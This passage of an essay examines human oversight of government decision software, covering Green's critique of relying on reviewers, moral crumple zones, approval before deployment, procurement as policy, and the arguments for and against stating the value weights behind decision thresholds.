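| Organ transplant committee | The formula and results for the whole waiting list | In the model, not in a patient's file | Yes, though it can miss one | Yes, usually with a board's approval | The body that runs the scheme |
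| Official checking a language model's list | Short descriptions, brief reasons and sometimes the prompt | Yes, with the full documents | Only by testing the prompt | Only if the official also sets policy | The head of the agency |
| Overseer under the EU's AI Act | One output and the system's instructions | Yes, with enough skill | Only if the employer states it | No | The employer |

People who deal with one case at a time are best at finding wrong facts. A caseworker hears about a job offer that an auditor with 50,000 records would never learn of. But a value weight shows up in the differences between cases, which only the auditor can see.

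Neither kind of knowledge brings the authority to change a weight. Caseworkers and assessors can change one only unofficially, by overriding a result or altering an answer. The auditor has no right to change one either, which seems correct. In the Mexican audit, the sign of one weight depended on whether the researchers measured in pesos or logarithms, and they had not been elected to make that choice.

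The transplant committees have both the view and the authority, yet the British formula still counted only five years of life. No one there had a duty to answer the people who objected. *Accountable Artificial Intelligence* (Busuioc, 2020) describes accountability as a relationship in which someone must give information to an outside body, explain their conduct to it and face possible consequences. By that standard, most of the checkers in the table are accountable for individual decisions, but hardly anyone has to explain a weight. The American lung committee comes closest, because it asked the public about its goals and published the points.

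### Green's argument against relying on reviewers

The best-known case against making a human reviewer the main safeguard is Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). Green surveyed 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents. Twenty restrict decisions made solely by software, 14 stress that staff keep their discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human input.

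Green's first premise is that people can't do what oversight policies ask of them. Automation bias persists despite training and explicit instructions to check the machine. Police in London who checked matches from live facial recognition judged them correct three times as often as they were. Explanations can make people trust a recommendation more even when it is wrong. Green also objects that agencies adopt software because it predicts better than their staff, then ask the same staff to find its mistakes, which is harder than making the predictions themselves.

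*AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026) similarly reports that people relied more over time on systems that gave them direct answers, and then missed even obvious errors.

The premise is too strong if it means reviewers never help. Green himself mentions the child-welfare screeners in Allegheny County, who often resisted faulty scores, though many reviewers lack their experience and access to records. Most of his evidence also concerns a question of fact, whether people make predictions more accurate.

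In simulated bail and sentencing decisions, he found that seeing a risk score led judges, law students and members of the public to give risk more weight relative to other considerations, apparently without realising it. A county that introduces a score to tell judges how risky a defendant is might therefore also change the judges' values, by changing how much they care about risk. The effect has limits, since Virginia's judges continued to favour young defendants after they began seeing scores.

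Green's second premise is that requiring a reviewer makes a flawed system look acceptable. An agency can praise its software's precision and, when critics complain, point to the human who checks it. Austria's employment service praised its system's objectivity while calling the result a mere "second opinion".

Green finds the same problem in *State v. Loomis*, a 2016 case about COMPAS, a commercial score that predicts reoffending. Wisconsin's Supreme Court let judges consider the score as long as they used their own discretion. It upheld Eric Loomis's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green objects that a score can improve sentencing only by changing some sentences, so a score that can't change any is useless. The court's position is a little less contradictory than that, since a score could affect the outcome of a close case without deciding it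 alone. But the court didn't say how much weight a judge may give the score.

Green adds that even perfect reviewers would not be enough. If police officers caught every false match, a facial recognition system would still expand surveillance, and it would be harder to oppose because it worked. This part of his argument matters most for value weights because it applies however good the reviewers are. A benefits officer who corrects every wrong prediction does not change the cost ratio.

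### Who gets the blame

Detroit police arrested a man because of a facial recognition match that was clearly wrong. According to Green, the three companies behind the system blamed the people who had used it. The police chief blamed "sloppy, sloppy investigative work", and the detective and the commanding officer were disciplined. The chief himself had said the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green thinks the chief and the companies bore more responsibility, because they had chosen to use the system.

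Elish (2019) named this pattern in *Moral Crumple Zones* after studying well-known accidents involving automated systems. A moral crumple zone is a person who gets blamed for something they had little control over. The name refers to the front of a car, which crumples in a crash to protect the driver. In an automated system, the person protects the technology by taking the blame, as EPIC, an organisation for ethnographers, explains in a notice for one of Elish's talks.

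When a weight is unstated, a reviewer can be blamed for someone else's choice even if the software makes no mistakes. Suppose a benefits office reviews every claim with at least a 7% chance of error, and a caseworker handles 100 claims that score exactly 7%. If he reviews them all, about 93 people go through a needless inquiry and complain about him. If he reviews none, about seven errors go through with his name on the file. The official who chose 7% meets none of these people, but if the threshold were stated, the caseworker could at least tell them whose decision it was.

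Green would still hold operators responsible for some things, judging them by what someone in their position could reasonably have done. A detective can be at fault for ignoring an alibi, while the chief is at fault for buying a system that was usually wrong.

*Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) criticises the phrase "human in the loop" for making this arrangement sound safe. It compares the phrase to greenwashing, in which companies make their products sound better for the environment than they are. The phrase fits a remotely operated robot, where sensors send information to a controller, the controller sends instructions back, and a person can join that circuit. Decisions about somebody's benefits usually lack this feedback. The claimant gets a letter, but the reviewer doesn't find out whether the decision was right.

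The metaphor is probably the lesser problem, since an office could rename its reviewer and change nothing else. Wilson and colleagues more usefully suggest asking anyone who uses the phrase what effect the person has and whether there is evidence for it. They cite Vaccaro and colleagues' survey of more than 100 studies, in which people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone. The losses were in decision tasks, while creative tasks showed gains.

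Staff and software together can be less accurate than the software alone but more accurate than the staff alone. Suppose staff are right 70% of the time, the software 80%, and the two together 76%. An agency that is legally barred from letting software decide would still gain from having its staff use it. The agency could not learn from these percentages which mistakes matter most.

### Approval before use

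Green concludes that the agency should have to justify a system before using it. The agency would write a report explaining why software is suitable for the decision and giving evidence that the planned human oversight works. The public or an elected body would then have to approve the report.

He would ban some uses, such as facial recognition by police. For the rest, he asks how much individual judgment the decision needs and how trustworthy the software is. If the decision needs little judgment and the software is reliable, software can do most of the work. If the decision needs a lot and the software is unreliable, people should decide alone. In between, people should decide unless rigorous research shows that the software helps them. The research would start with quick experiments on members of the public, move on to the agency's own staff, and continue after the launch.

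Green suggests that software may suit "pure prediction problems" but not decisions that balance a prediction against other things. This distinction is hard to apply, because even choosing which benefit claims to review, which seems to be pure prediction, requires a weight for one kind of error relative to the other. Almost any decision would be unsuitable for software by this test unless someone had already set the weight.

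The research would also need a weight. Suppose that in a trial, staff who see the software's scores catch 20 more errors and carry out 60 more needless reviews. If a missed error is four times as bad as a needless review, the software has helped, because 80 is more than 60. If it is only twice as bad, the software has made things worse, because 40 is less than 60. To show an improvement, an agency therefore has to state the weight it uses. This may be the most important benefit of Green's proposal, though he doesn't present it as one.

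For the approval stage, he points to Cambridge, Massachusetts, where departments have needed the city council's permission to use surveillance technology since 2018. The department publishes a report, and the council discusses it at an open meeting before voting. For state and federal agencies, he suggests the American procedure for new regulations. The agency publishes a draft, accepts comments and explains how the final version responds to them, and courts often check that it did.

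### Cost, delay and capacity

Delay is the most serious objection. While officials deliberate, people keep making the decisions, possibly badly. In the large bail study, 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. In Northampton County, a randomised trial linked risk scores to fewer later reports of maltreatment, so waiting there could have left children in danger.

The threshold formula from the benefits office also applies to this choice. Suppose a good tool would prevent 10 serious injuries a month, so delaying it for a year's review would allow 120 injuries. Suppose also that a bad tool would cause 1,000 injuries before anyone withdrew it, and that a review would always identify a bad tool. The review is worth the delay if the chance that the tool is bad exceeds 120/(120 + 1,000), or about 11%. For a tool that orders office supplies, the possible harm is so small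 that a long review would rarely be worthwhile. Green limits his proposal to high-stakes uses for a similar reason.

A government could reduce the delay by approving a limited trial first. In Dane County, the court showed scores to the judge in randomly selected cases, which produced evidence while the system was in use. A trial might become permanent because staff get used to it, so the approval should expire on a fixed date.

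Cost is a smaller problem for a national ministry than for a rural county. An experiment that costs £200,000 adds 20p to each decision if the software will make a million of them, and £100 if it will make 2,000. Counties that use the same tool could share the research, although each would still have to choose its own weights.

Many agencies also lack the staff to write such a report. Researchers asked 42 agencies in 23 American states for records about six algorithmic programmes, and only Allegheny County supplied both its algorithm and substantial detail about how it was made. Most agencies had no record of what problem the software was supposed to solve. One could reply that an agency shouldn't use a system on people if it can't explain it. That is persuasive for decisions about jail or child protection, but the rule would leave poorer places with whatever they had before.

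Public approval also has limits. Most voters will never have a benefit claim reviewed, and they might approve a ratio that gives no weight to a claimant's worry. Green's outright bans would not prevent this. A threshold can also change after the vote. The British benefits department's threshold probably changed when it hired more reviewing agents. A council would need to approve both the initial threshold and how it may change.

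### Buying software as making policy

Agencies often buy these systems from private companies, and purchasing rules focus on price and fair competition. Mulligan and Bamberger (2019) argue in *Procurement as Policy* that this lets vendors make public policy without anyone noticing. American law exempts contracts from the usual requirement to invite public comment, and a losing bidder can challenge a purchase far more easily than a person the software later scores can. In the *Loomis* case, even the federal government's lawyers said it was unclear how COMPAS took gender into account.

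One example involves food stamps, which help poor Americans buy groceries. In 2002 the Department of Agriculture barred several shops that served Somali and other East African customers, because software had found signs of fraud. Customers had made large purchases minutes apart, often for whole-dollar amounts. A reporter found ordinary explanations. Women without cars shopped together and bought in bulk, sometimes a whole goat, and they ordered halal meat by the dollar instead of the pound. Using one definition of suspicious behaviour for every community was a policy decision, though it probably looked like a technical one.

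Mulligan and Bamberger propose that agencies treat such design choices like regulations. The agency would gather expert advice, invite the public to take part and give reasons that a court could examine. They want this only when a choice limits what officials can later decide or settles a question of values, which excludes software that merely manages supplies.

Courts have already applied similar tests to numbers. In 1974 a federal appeals court ruled that the public should have had a chance to comment on a formula for granting parole. In 1987 the same court ruled likewise on exact limits for contaminants in food, even though the regulator called them non-binding. In 1996 another court rejected an internal memo that interpreted "appropriate" fences for dangerous animals as fences eight feet high. A rule to review claims above a 20% chance of error looks much like the eight-foot requirement.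 However, officials had written down the numbers in these cases, and a court might rule differently on a threshold that changes with daily staffing.

The professors also recommend "contestable design", which means building software so that people can see and question its value-laden settings. HunchLab, a program that directs police patrols, lets each community decide how much more important it is to prevent a murder than a burglary. For facial recognition, the professors want staff to be able to see and easily adjust how confident the software must be before it reports a match.

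Reviewers should be able to see the settings, but only the policy-maker should be able to change them. If 50 benefits officers can each move the threshold, a claimant's chance of a review depends on who opens the file, which is the same problem as with the 62 bail judges. Mulligan and Bamberger cite design research that recommends letting users record their disagreement with a system. A reviewer could then object to the threshold without secretly applying her own.

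Making settings visible doesn't ensure that people use them. The teams in Douglas County ignored the removal rates on their screens. The way software displays its results can also undo a carefully chosen weight. When radiologists used software to look for breast cancer, they examined the scans it marked as suspicious and caught many of its false alarms. They seldom looked closely at the scans it marked as normal, so they failed to catch almost all the cancers it had missed. If a hospital considered a missed cancer far worse than a false alarm, most of its human checking would have gone to the less serious kind of error.

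Mulligan and Bamberger wanted agencies without experts to get help from shared teams modelled on the US Digital Service and 18F, two groups of government technologists. In 2025 the Trump administration renamed the Digital Service the US DOGE Service and closed 18F. A central team can help many agencies, but it can also impose one administration's priorities on all of them, so it should advise on weights without setting them.

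### Reasons to leave a weight unstated

All these proposals assume that stating a weight does more good than harm. The law professors Guido Calabresi and Philip Bobbitt (1978) gave a serious reason to doubt this. A society that can't save everyone has to choose who lives, but it also wants to go on believing that life is priceless. *Tragic choices* argues that societies therefore look for ways of choosing that hide the conflict, such as a jury, which reaches a verdict without giving reasons. Calabresi and Bobbitt recognised that such methods sacrifice honesty.

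An essay in Time about the coronavirus pandemic describes the same habit. Andrew Cuomo, then governor of New York, tweeted that nobody's mother was expendable and that he would not put a dollar figure on human life. The essay calls this misleading, because a shortage forces people to compare lives whether or not they use dollars.

The defence of unstated weights works for a jury partly because each jury decides one case and then disbands. Another jury might decide a similar case differently, so nobody can easily infer the weights from the verdicts. Software applies the same weights to thousands of people and usually keeps a record, which an auditor or a journalist may later examine. An agency that hides its weights therefore risks the public learning both what they are and that officials concealed them.

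Most of the decisions in these cases aren't tragic in this sense. Saying that a missed overpayment is four times as bad as an unnecessary phone interview doesn't threaten the belief that life is priceless. Organ transplants do raise the problem. Since 2023, the United States has published the points it uses to allocate donor lungs, and nobody seems to have measured whether this made people value life less.

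A lottery is one of the older ways to avoid ranking lives, and it does suit software. If two patients' scores are almost equal, a program can choose between them at random, which avoids treating a tiny difference in score as a difference in what their lives are worth. Someone still has to decide how close the scores must be for the lottery to apply.

Cass Sunstein, another American law professor, made a milder case for silence in "Incompletely Theorized Agreements" (1995). He observed that people who disagree about fundamental principles can often agree on what to do in a particular case. Judges with different theories of punishment, for example, may agree that a sentence is too long. By leaving the theory out, they can settle the case without telling anyone that their deepest beliefs are wrong. Lindblom thought much the same about administrators who agree on a policy.

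Sunstein's argument applies to software better than the defence of hidden choices does, because it defends silence about reasons. Officials can publish a ratio of 4:1 without agreeing on why it is right. Agreement on a few cases, however, doesn't carry over to software. Suppose a committee agrees about 20 sample claims, and any ratio between 3:1 and 6:1 would fit all its answers. The threshold could then be anywhere between about 14% and 25%. If 800 of the office's 10,000 claims score between those figures, the committee hasn't decided whether to review them. Human officials could settle such claims as they came up, but a program must have a threshold from the first day. The committee should look at some of the 800 before it chooses a threshold.

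The risk of gaming is the one objection to disclosure that gets stronger when software applies a rule identically, because a trick that might work on only some caseworkers will work on the program every time. Some American cities have given this reason for refusing to release records about their algorithms, according to Mulligan and Bamberger.

Knowing a weight helps a cheat only if he can act on it. Knowing that an office uses 4:1 doesn't tell him how to lower his score. A published price limit is easier to exploit. If Australia's disability agency automatically approved equipment under $1,200, a dishonest supplier could split a $2,000 chair into two $1,000 invoices. The agency could check a random sample of approved claims to catch this.

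Where publishing the weight would help cheats, the agency can still record it and show it to fewer people, as firms in Europe may do with trade secrets. An auditor or a parliamentary committee could examine a fraud model's full settings in private, and the agency could publish only the ratio of missed errors to needless reviews.
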